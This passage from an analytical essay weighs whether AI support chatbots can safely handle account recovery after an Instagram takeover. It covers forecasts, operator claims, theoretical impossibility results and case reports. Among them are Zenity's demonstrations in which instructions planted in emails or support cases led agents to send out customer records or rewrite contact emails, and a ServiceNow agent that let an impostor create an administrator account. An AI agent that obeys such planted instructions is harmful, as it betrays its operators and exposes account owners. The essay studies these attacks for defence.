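Schneier's position is also less absolute than his blog post suggests. Five months earlier, he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan discussed the underlying weakness at more length in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026). They attribute it partly to training choices, such as making models overconfident and eager to please, and partly to gaps in engineering. They call prompt injection unsolvable, but a few lines later they admit that nobody knows whether someone could build a language model immune to it. They advise operators to choose two of three qualities for an AI agent, because it can't be fast, smart and secure at once. For a drive-through restaurant, they would choose fast and secure, with a model trained only on food orders that passes everything else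 to a manager.

That is an engineering solution, and much of it would suit a support desk. Both camps agree that the language model must not control access to the account, but they disagree about how much useful work a chatbot can do once something else controls it. If the user can supply a proof that ordinary code can verify, such as a saved backup code, the chatbot can still do quite a lot, and Schneier's objection is much weaker. His objection still holds when someone has to judge whether Ruth's story is true, because a fixed check has nothing to compare it with. The Instagram failure seems to have been of the first type, so it is weaker evidence for his conclusion than he suggested.

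### As gullible as a person, or worse?

Goldin treats chatbots and human staff as about equally easy to fool. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but adds that using one is not always feasible or affordable. This prediction comes from a company that sells models, and a platform answering millions of routine questions may well choose a cheaper model. The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with ordinary scams misleading.

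Schneier and Raghavan think current models are "far more gullible than people." A fast-food worker has instincts about what is normal, remembers who has behaved well before, and has been trained on when to call the boss. Above all, people pause when something feels off. They say language models turn all of this context into text and tend to answer rather than admit doubt. They mention a Taco Bell ordering system that reportedly crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, an order a human would have laughed at. But they also recall a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees, which is worse than anything a chatbot has done in the Instagram case.

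Several writers apply the idea to Meta. Stack Overflow describes a hypothetical support worker who sees a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email, senses something wrong and refuses. It argues that companies never wrote many of their security rules into software because they relied on support workers' judgment, so when a chatbot replaces those workers, the rules disappear unnoticed. LMG Security (2026), a consulting firm, adds that automation removed the human victims could appeal to afterwards, and recommends a separate recovery route that the chatbot cannot change.

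However, the idea that a human support worker would have been suspicious is a guess. A clerk who believed that the system would reject a wrong address might have done the same thing without thinking. Most of the victims were also less prominent than the Obama White House, and a clerk has no particular reason to be suspicious when the owner of an account named after a common first name reports losing access to their email. Still, someone handling the fiftieth such request in a week might have mentioned it to a colleague.

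A chatbot could also be worse overall than human staff even if it were no easier to fool in a single conversation. A story that works on one employee may fail on the next, but a platform typically runs the same model with the same instructions in every chat, so wording that works once has a good chance of working again until the operator changes something. Hackers can then share that wording, as they did on Telegram. Comparing chatbots with human staff therefore requires measuring how often a single attempt succeeds and how many attempts can follow before somebody intervenes. None of these commentators provides either measurement. The Instagram case can't provide them either, because the model there seems to have forwarded a request that the code behind it should have blocked.

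### More attacks, but how many?

Nearly all the experts predict more attacks. FDD wrote that Instagram would not be the last case. Bradbury made the same prediction in *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*, published on the website of Malwarebytes, which advertises its identity theft protection further down the page. Google Cloud expected "a significant rise" in targeted attacks on companies' AI systems in 2026. It says its forecast combines the judgment of several Google security teams, including the incident responders at Mandiant. These teams see many real attacks, so their expectation of a rise deserves to be taken seriously, but Google Cloud doesn't give a figure for it.

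Executives at Experian, which helps companies respond to data breaches, predicted that AI agents "may overtake human error" as the leading cause of breaches, according to Claims Journal (2026). Because they said only that this "may" happen, the forecast can't be proven wrong.

In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It also predicted that 15% would have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. If growth is steady, the first share would rise by about 41% a year and the second by about 50%. The number of affected applications would rise faster than these shares, because companies keep adding applications. If the number of applications doubled between 2025 and 2029, ten times as many would have a major incident in 2029 as in 2025.

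Gartner gives dates for its predictions, which most experts don't, but the predictions are hard to use. In its announcement, Gartner doesn't explain how it measured the 2025 figures or projected them forward, and it doesn't define "minor" or "major." The forecast also covers business applications of all kinds and focuses on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, which a support chatbot might not use.

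In March, Gartner (2026) also predicted that incidents involving custom-built AI applications would take up half of companies' incident response effort by 2028. This forecast measures effort rather than frequency, and the firm's own analyst said such incidents take longer to resolve. If each took three times as long as an ordinary incident, they would take up half the effort while making up only a quarter of the cases. In June, Gartner (2026) named prompt injection and the compromise of AI applications among four threats where attackers hold a significant advantage, but again gave no count of incidents. Gartner (2025) had earlier predicted that AI agents would halve the time needed to exploit exposed accounts by 2027, but that forecast concerns AI as the attacker's tool rather than the target.

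A Gartner prediction is relevant to the dispute over what caused the Instagram failure. In August, Gartner (2026) said that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections". In an invitation to an October event, *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026), Gartner said instead that the attacks would exploit access control problems, with prompt injection as a primary way in. In the second version, the two are parts of one attack, in which someone misleads the model and a missing access check lets the resulting action go ahead. That is a sensible description of the general problem, although the Instagram hackers apparently needed only the missing check. The August version appeared in an announcement that the market for securing AI would reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, and predictions of danger help promote that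 market. Both versions give only the share of successful attacks, so they don't show whether the total will rise or fall.

Forrester, a competing research firm, made the simpler prediction that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals. The prediction appeared in *Predictions 2026* and was public by October 2, 2025, when SecurityBrief New Zealand published *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025). The Instagram takeovers arguably fulfilled the first half, if a support assistant that resets passwords counts as agentic. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Meta lost a job over them. Forrester gave no probability, and at least one public breach was fairly likely given how many companies were deploying agents.

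On the prediction market Manifold, users trade with play money, and the price of a bet serves as the group's estimate of probability. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* stood at 70% for any incident involving prompt injection in a working product that year. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which covered only companies worth more than $10 billion, stood at 21%. Both markets were small, so a few enthusiastic users could have moved the price. Both were also about whether something would happen at least once, so a platform cannot use them to estimate how many attacks to expect.

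These forecasts broadly agree on the direction, but none gives a figure for attacks on support chatbots or for account takeovers through them.

### What operators concede and what they advertise

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, which can use instructions hidden in a web page, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent mode in its ChatGPT Atlas browser gave attackers more to attack, according to Fortune (2025). It also called deterministic guarantees "challenging," The Decoder reported. The same announcement still set the goal that people should trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend." OpenAI's advice to users included keeping the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and avoiding broad instructions.

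By March 2026, OpenAI had reported that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT failed because the model was trained to refuse. If the model does not refuse, a second system checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to an outsider, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI's claim gives no exact failure rate and covers only the attacks it knows about. It also concerns an assistant that works for its user, so it is little evidence of how the same model would perform for a platform whose user is lying.

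Google's warning of a significant rise also concerns companies' AI systems in general, and Google sells security services as well as AI. Microsoft is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, along with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its brief, the forum acknowledges ongoing work on prompt injection and on safeguards for the tools that agents use. It recommends audit logs, which investigators need after an incident, only "where appropriate." They would probably always be appropriate for a chatbot that can change a login email.

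Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, partly for customer service. In a May announcement, Salesforce (2026) called the resolution of support cases by agents and humans "the future of every customer interaction." The promotional pages of its annual report for fiscal 2026 describe its platform as the "trusted" place for agents to work. Salesforce supports its sales pitch with figures, including 112 trillion records brought in over the year and $800 million in annual recurring revenue from its agent products, up 169%. Customers can't compare the claim of being "trusted" with a competitor's the way they can compare these figures.

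The contrast is sharpest at Meta, where the security guidance and the marketing concern the same kind of product. In October 2025, its Rule of Two called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. The product page for its support assistant promised "Solutions, not just suggestions," according to 404 Media, and listed account security and recovery among them. Both statements can be true, since a company can build a useful service despite a weakness it understands. But a user who reads only the product page will not learn that Meta's own engineers advise against letting such an agent act without supervision.

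### Claims that evidence could test

Several of these opinions can be restated so that a measurement could prove them wrong:

- **The chatbot was incidental at Instagram.** The same request, sent to the old recovery service without a language model, would also have produced a reset link.
- **Chatbots are more gullible than people.** Given the same false story, the same permissions and the same written policy, a chatbot makes the forbidden change more often than human support staff do.
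- **Better models resist better.** The attack success rate falls as models become more capable, and eventually drops below the rate for human staff, as OpenAI expects.
- **Fixed checks work whatever the model believes.** With proof of ownership enforced in code on every route, no conversation leads to an unauthorized change. The same test should count how many honest owners the check locks out.
- **Attacks are increasing.** The number of attempts per support chatbot rises from year to year, so that growth in the number of chatbots cannot explain the whole increase.
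- **Testing before launch pays off.** D'Hoinne (2025), in *Predicts 2026*, a Gartner report, forecasts that organizations that skip offensive testing before launch will face twice as many incidents by 2028. A fair comparison would have to allow for the fact that organizations that test may be more careful in other ways, and may also notice more of their incidents.

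## Other reported failures, of chatbots and of human support desks

Meta blames the Instagram takeovers on a missing check in the code behind its chatbot. One incident is not enough to tell whether chatbots usually fail that way. The people who found or investigated six other chatbot failures have published accounts of them. In one case, researchers talked the model into misusing its permissions. In another, the system accepted an email address as proof of identity. In the other four, the failure was in ordinary software or passwords around the chatbot. Human support desks have also given strangers access, and one research team measured how often.

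### A model that obeyed strangers

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build AI agents with little or no programming. Microsoft promoted it with the example of a customer service agent from the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent read incoming emails, looked up missing details in customer databases and forwarded each request to the right employee. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified replica of this agent and attacked it by email.

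Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the researchers put instructions to the agent in their messages. Without any employee having to click on anything, the agent revealed which files and tools it had, then emailed the researchers an entire internal file, followed by dozens of customer records from a connected Salesforce database.

This was prompt injection. The agent had permission to read the records and to send email, so other software had no basis for blocking it. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, one of the researchers, said that such agents often filter incoming and outgoing text, but "there's no filter between the LLM [large language model] and its tools," according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025). A fixed check between the model and its tools could have restricted the agent to sending customer records to the company's own staff, which was all its job required.

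No real customer lost data in the demonstration. The replica's file had about ten rows, and McKinsey's agent may have had protections that the replica lacked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the demonstration "sobering", though its writer is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped.

Zenity reported the weakness to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix 62 days later and paid Zenity $8,000. The original messages stopped working, but Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said that the same instructions in different words would still work. Microsoft did not describe the fix, but Zenity inferred from its own tests that it was mainly a filter for malicious messages.

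In another Zenity demonstration, instructions planted in a support case made Salesforce's Einstein assistant replace the email address in every contact record. Messages to customers would then have gone to the attacker first. Salesforce responded differently, saying its engineers were already working on a fix but giving no date, and closed the report, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of its August 2025 demonstrations.

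Tenable, another security company, ran a test closer to account support. Its researchers built a travel-booking agent and gave it invented customer data. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that simple prompts could get past the identity checks, extract card details and alter financial records. The checks were apparently instructions to the model, like the two-out-of-four rule at the simulated bank.

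### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to run internal IT support. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can reset passwords and file support tickets, and employees can also reach it through other programs such as Slack. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider could impersonate any user by supplying that user's email address.

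ServiceNow had made two mistakes. It gave every customer the same secret key for authenticating the programs that connect to the chatbot, so anyone who learned the key could use it everywhere. The software also matched the requester to an account by email address alone, without asking for a second factor.

Costello considered these mistakes a "relatively minimal" risk on their own. An impostor could send misleading messages to human support staff but could not read the replies. The mistakes became serious because ServiceNow had also connected the chatbot to AI agents, including one that could create almost any record in the system. In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new administrator account for him. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but it accepted the answer from the same conversation, so Costello could confirm his own requests.

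A more skeptical model would probably not have helped much, because administrators do create accounts and the system had identified the user to the agent as an administrator.

ServiceNow replaced the shared key and removed the powerful agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), it updated most of the systems it hosts within a week of Costello's report and gave patches to customers who run the software themselves. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Nobody has published the number of vulnerable organizations, but AppOmni says that nearly half of its customers in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the two affected applications. AppOmni also calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, in an article that ends by promoting its own protection for ServiceNow.

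Weak identity checks may be fairly common. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report that many of the agents tested over a few weekends did not properly establish who was asking. The testing earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws.

### Ordinary flaws around the chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use a hiring website where a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts. In June 2025, the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed because the chatbot seemed to be limited to preset replies. They then logged in through the staff login page with "123456" as both username and password, according to ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* Next they found an "insecure direct object reference" (IDOR), a flaw that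 meant the system fetched applicants' records by number without checking whether the person asking was allowed to see them.

The two flaws exposed about 64 million records. That figure probably comes from the number assigned to the researchers' own test application, which was roughly 64,185,742. One person can apply several times, so it is not a count of people. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk* reports that, according to Paradox.ai, some of the conversations may have contained no personal data. The company also said the researchers had viewed only five chats with candidates' information and that no other outsider had used the account.

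The password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it, and Paradox.ai confirmed the full repair the next evening. The account had been idle since 2019. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that none of the company's yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break in with permission, had found it, and that the company had also passed audits for two security standards in 2019. A red team that only talked to Olivia would have missed it and might have reported that the chatbot was secure.

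Thieves stole data through Drift, Salesloft's chat product for sales teams, without needing to chat with it. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases using access tokens, strings of characters that let one program use another without logging in each time. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves obtained these tokens and used them from August 8 until at least August 18, 2025. Their requests would have looked to Salesforce like Drift's own.

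The thieves exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. The data included support cases, where customers sometimes paste such credentials. Google, whose threat researchers investigated, knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. On August 28, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9 to read email in a few accounts.

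Rehme, Piontek and Marx, in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, describe a flaw in an AI assistant in use at a large, unnamed organization. Its server was running in a developer mode that responds to errors with a page of technical details, and that page displayed the administrator's password. The researchers could use the password to read every conversation and uploaded file and change how the assistant behaved. They also found valid access tokens for the organization's staff directory, which held profiles of millions of current and former employees. They retrieved a sample to confirm the access and reported the problem, which the organization has since fixed.

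A flaw in ChatGPT's website could have led directly to account takeover. Goyal (2026) explains in *Do the Math* that an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation containing hidden code, which ran with a logged-in user's access as soon as they opened the link. In tests, the code read a private conversation and sent it to an outside server. The fault lay in how the website displayed interactive content, and the attack did not involve tricking the model. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26, 2026, and paid a $5,000 bounty. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought this was "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

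Chat records have also leaked from companies that store or process them. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files from the AI service 302.ai in open storage. They included more than 144,000 chat logs, though Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. In November, a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, exposed some users' chats with the AI in Notion, a note-taking app, according to Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026).

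### What failed in each case

| What failed | System | What an outsider could do | Who found it | Known exposure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model was persuaded | Replica of a Copilot Studio service agent | Obtain customer records by email | Zenity Labs | Test data only | Original messages blocked after 62 days |
| An identity check was weak | ServiceNow Virtual Agent | Pass as any user and create an administrator account | AppOmni | Unknown; no evidence of misuse | Most hosted systems within 7 days |
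| Surrounding software or credentials | Paradox.ai's Olivia | Read applicants' chats and contact details | Carroll and Curry | About 64 million records; five chats viewed | Password disabled within 2 hours, full repair confirmed next day |
| Surrounding software or credentials | Salesloft Drift | Export customer data with stolen tokens | Criminals; Google investigated | More than 700 organizations potentially affected | Salesforce tokens canceled 12 days after misuse began |
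| Surrounding software or credentials | Unnamed organization's assistant | Read all chats and look up employees | Rehme and colleagues | Millions of employee profiles within reach | Fixed, date not published |
| Surrounding software or credentials | ChatGPT shared links | Act as the user who opened the link | Goyal and colleagues | Unknown | Fixed October 26, 2026 |

Six cases are far too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is. Criminals are known to have exploited only one of these flaws, the Drift tokens, and they apparently did not need to fool a model in that case or at Instagram. They presumably prefer the easiest method, so they may try to fool models more often once companies have blocked the simpler attacks.

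The categories also overlap. ServiceNow's shared key was both a badly managed credential and part of a weak identity check. Zenity's replica accepted email from anyone, which is a missing restriction as well as an opening for persuasion. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) describes a flaw that required both planted instructions and weak separation between accounts.

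The categories still matter for deciding what to fix. A model that resisted manipulation perfectly would have stopped Zenity's attack but probably none of the other five. A fixed check on each tool call could have stopped Zenity's attack, and also Costello's if it had required real proof of identity. Neither would have done much against someone who already had Drift's tokens or the administrator's password, because that person could bypass the chatbot.

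The ServiceNow case also suggests that a chatbot can make a missing check more harmful. The weak check let Costello in, but the AI agent made it possible to turn a minor flaw into control of the whole system. Rehme and colleagues similarly argue that an AI assistant needs credentials for documents, calendars and staff directories to be useful, so an ordinary mistake on its server exposes more than the same mistake on a simpler website would.

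### How human support desks failed

The best measurement of human support desks comes from mobile phone carriers. In a SIM swap, a carrier moves a customer's phone number to a new SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to its number. A thief who gets a carrier to do this receives the victim's calls and text messages, including login codes. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how well five American carriers prevented this.

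The Princeton University team created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each at every carrier. They used each account for at least a week to give it some history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service about each of the 50 accounts, said the SIM card seemed faulty and asked to switch to a new one. They played a weak attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number but could influence some of the account's history in advance. The callers followed a script and used no pressure or charm. If they could not answer a security question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten.

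The carriers made the swap in 39 of the 50 cases, or 78%.

| Carrier | Swaps made (of 10) | How the caller got through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No authentication (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | No authentication (3) |

In 30 of these 39 calls, the caller correctly answered a question that the carrier accepted as proof of identity. The carriers had chosen poor questions, because an outsider could arrange the answers in advance. Callers could also fail several questions in a row and still succeed by answering one correctly. Most of these swaps were failures of policy more than of individual judgment, though a suspicious representative might have refused anyway.

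In the other nine calls, the representative changed the account without authenticating the caller. Lee and colleagues conclude that the carriers' systems did not enforce the checks and left them to the staff. They recommend better training but stress that it is not enough on its own. Some representatives also gave away information. One at AT&T told a caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer.

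The study made only ten calls per carrier, so its success rates are imprecise. A carrier where all ten calls succeeded could have a true success rate as low as about 74%, and one where three succeeded could have a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The study also covered only prepaid accounts, and a handful of later calls gave a slight indication that some carriers protected other customers better. An official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, nevertheless cited the study as showing that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed, though 50 staged calls are weak evidence for a national rate.

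Clorox, which makes cleaning products, blames a cyberattack in August 2023 on a human help desk run by its contractor Cognizant. Clorox's lawsuit includes transcripts of the calls. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, a caller posing as an employee got two passwords reset on August 11, then had the employee's 2FA reset. He called twice more that day for further resets, and the desk changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The complaint alleges that nobody verified who he was. He then took over the account of an employee in IT security the same way.

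Clorox says it had updated its rules that January to require a verification tool, or the name of the employee's manager if the tool was unavailable. The agent allegedly used neither and did not send the emails that should have notified the employee and the manager of the reset. Clorox puts its damages at $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own cybersecurity was "inept." These are claims in a lawsuit, but if the transcripts are accurate, the desk could reset a password without following the verification rule.

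### Comparing chatbots with human staff

No study seems to have measured how long an attack attempt takes with a chatbot or a human support desk, but a rough estimate is possible. If a support call takes 15 minutes, 300 attempts take 75 hours. If a chat has ten replies of five seconds each, 300 attempts take about four hours, and a program could run many of them at once, unattended. This advantage matters only if an attacker needs many attempts, and at the three largest carriers in the Princeton study, every first call worked.

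Software can also count attempts more easily than a call center can, because a clerk may not know what a colleague did an hour earlier. A platform could block all recovery requests for an account after the third failure, whichever chat they came from. In the Clorox case, apparently nobody intervened despite repeated resets for one employee in a single day. Lee and colleagues suggest that carriers delay a SIM swap for 24 hours and notify the customer after failed authentication, and a chatbot's operator could do the same.

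The Princeton results only partly support the common assumption that people are less consistent than machines, which could help or hurt security. At AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, all 30 attempts succeeded, so a method that worked once on staff would probably work again, much as it would on a chatbot. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the result depended on who answered. That protected some accounts, but an attacker could have called again. If each call to US Mobile had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three calls would have been about 66%.

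A single software flaw usually affects more people than a single human mistake. Each careless representative in the Princeton study gave away one phone number, while the flaws at Paradox.ai exposed tens of millions of records. But the loss of one account can also do great damage, as it did at Clorox, where the caller got into the account of an employee with privileged access.

Fixes can spread faster in software too. ServiceNow protected most of its hosted customers in a week, and Paradox.ai disabled its bad password in under two hours. The carriers were slower. The Princeton team warned them in July 2019, and T-Mobile said in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers. The other four had not closed their gaps when the study came out, according to Techdirt's *Study Shows The Internet Is Hugely Vulnerable To SIM Hijacking Attacks*. The FCC adopted rules requiring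 better authentication in November 2023, more than four years after the warning.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the carriers, since one company can repair its own product faster than a regulator can change an industry. T-Mobile's six months is the closer comparison. Microsoft took two months to block Zenity's messages and may not have fixed the underlying weakness, so repairing a manipulable chatbot can be slow and incomplete even though it is software. The fast repairs involved keys, passwords and permissions. Carriers could have added fixed checks to their own systems too.

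This evidence doesn't show whether chatbots are easier to deceive than people. The Princeton callers mostly exploited weak identity-check questions, Zenity attacked a replica, and nobody tried the same false story on both a chatbot and a human under the same rules.

### Failures that go unreported

Case reports cover only failures that someone discovered and published, so they are probably not representative. Security companies have reason to publish striking flaws in well-known products, while a chatbot that withstands a month of attacks rarely makes the news. Criminals with a working method have good reason to keep it secret, and hackers seem to have known about the Instagram flaw for months before the public did.

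Persuading a chatbot may also be harder to detect than the use of a stolen password. If someone talks a chatbot into changing an account, the records show a customer's request followed by an action the chatbot was allowed to take. Nobody may notice until the owner complains, and the company may then blame a stolen password. If so, successful persuasion is more common than you would think from its single row in the table.

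Companies can often keep a flaw private if they fix it before anyone is known to have misused it. The users of the assistant that Rehme and colleagues examined may never learn that strangers could read their conversations. The reliability of a claim that nobody exploited a flaw also depends on how well the company's logs would have recorded any misuse.

The chatbot cases don't include failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. The Princeton team could calculate one because it chose its accounts in advance and counted the 11 refusals as well as the 39 swaps.

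## Theoretical arguments about letting a language model decide

A platform that lets a language model decide who gets into an account needs to know what holds for every conversation an attacker could choose, and there are endlessly many. A case report covers only a few conversations with one system. Theoretical arguments can sometimes show what holds for all of them, as long as their assumptions fit the system.

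### Instructions and data in one stream

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form field, such as the one for a name, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it as a command.

Programmers have a reliable defence, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the user's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains. If someone enters a command as their name, the database stores it as a name and does not run it.

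Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, but in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against the comparison. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues roughly as follows:

- A language model receives the operator's instructions and the user's text as one sequence, and all it does with the sequence is predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).
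- Nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on.
- Therefore a rule in the operator's instructions is just more text, and it cannot guarantee that the model will obey it over something the user wrote.

A parameterised query works because the database receives commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both through one. Operators put labels around the user's text or warn the model not to trust it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. A platform can remove labels forged by an attacker, but the model's tendency to follow the genuine ones is still learned in training.

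The argument is sound, but people sometimes read too much into it. It shows that there is no guarantee against failure, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail. A human clerk also hears the manager's orders and the customer's demands in the same language, and most clerks can tell them apart most of the time.

It also doesn't fit the Instagram case well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can still end up in a tool call even if the system separates instructions from data perfectly. When Ruth types "I lost my email, please link this new one," she is a user making the kind of request the chatbot exists to handle, and the new address is data. A thief can send the same sentence, and a model that never confused data with instructions could still put his address into the command.

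### What the impossibility results assume

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 turn this intuition into mathematics. Each concerns a defense at a particular place in the system.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) define a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model has this property if its decisions about refusals and tool calls depend only on what the user's text means, so that a request gets the same decision in plain English as in a scrambled encoding. They prove that if a model processes trusted and untrusted text together, no mechanism inside it can guarantee this property.

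One step of the proof concerns an observer who sees part of the model's internal state and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the best possible observer is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of states that the two kinds of text produce. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the observer is wrong 5% of the time. For the deeper layers of the model, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it.

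Another step in the argument is that training covers a finite number of phrasings, while a request can be phrased in endless ways. This shows that nobody can certify the untested phrasings, not that one of them works. The point would apply to almost any learned system. In Pant and colleagues' own small trial, two models refused all five attacks, though the wording of the refusals varied. They also state that the theorem doesn't apply if a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls, so it doesn't cover fixed checks.

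Other defenses use a wrapper that rewrites prompts to make them safe before they reach the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that no such wrapper can give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe, all at the same time. As a prompt changes gradually from safe to unsafe, the wrapper must leave it unchanged right up to the boundary. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, the wrapper must also leave the prompt at the boundary unchanged, and that prompt is no longer strictly safe.

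The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the doubt is about how relevant the theorem is in practice. A prompt exactly on the threshold may do no harm. The stronger conclusion, that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, needs a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises near the threshold. The theorem also doesn't cover a flat rule such as "no proof of ownership, no change", because the outcome under such a rule changes abruptly rather than gradually.

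*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) is about filters that use little computation and so run much faster than the model they protect. An attacker can hide a malicious prompt in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve it, but the filter doesn't. The theorem assumes that the puzzles are secure and uses a model constructed to have this weakness, so it doesn't show that any particular support chatbot has it.

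*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers guards that inspect the output of a model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a perfect guard, one that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted, exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a given text breaks it. For example, a list of banned phrases is decidable, but "Never output a program that will do harm" is not. Real chatbots have a length limit, so a perfect guard for them exists in principle, though possibly nobody knows how to build it. Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem puts no lower bound on the average error, so an imperfect guard may still be a good one.

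All of these results are about judging text. A platform that wants to protect accounts can also apply its rule to the action, and the mathematical results for that case are much more favorable.

### Privileges held on behalf of others

The argument about privileges is older than language models and doesn't depend on them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

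Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to keep them apart. Nobody had to persuade the compiler, since it had no judgment to influence. More generally, if a program has its own privileges and acts on requests from people who lack them, and the system checks only the program's privileges, then anyone who can make a request can use those privileges. This description fits a support chatbot that is allowed to change any account, as well as a web form or a clerk at a phone carrier whose computer accepts whatever the clerk enters.

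Hardy's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, a weak identity check at ServiceNow did little harm until the company connected the chatbot to powerful agents. A platform that adds a tool to a chatbot therefore has to re-examine conversations that used to be harmless.

If the compiler had only checked for the name of the billing file, the other sensitive files in the directory would have remained exposed, as would any added later. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors." Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it.

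Account recovery could use a one-time pass. After the verification system confirms that someone owns account 123, it issues a pass that names that account and allows one change of address. The chatbot hands the pass to the account service, which accepts nothing else, so a thief can't change the address by giving the chatbot the owner's username.

David C thinks that a classical confused deputy can be fixed but that a language model is "inherently confusable." He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A logged-out stranger has almost no privileges, so a chatbot talking to one should be able to do only what a public recovery form would allow, and any further ability adds attack surface.

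OpenAI suggests giving an AI agent the same controls a human agent would have in the same situation. This is good advice where the human controls are effective. The phone carriers in the Princeton study left some checks to their staff, and a chatbot set up the same way would have the same weakness.

### A check that no conversation can reach

The case for fixed checks is the easiest of these arguments to state as a proof:

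- Every change of email address goes through the account service.
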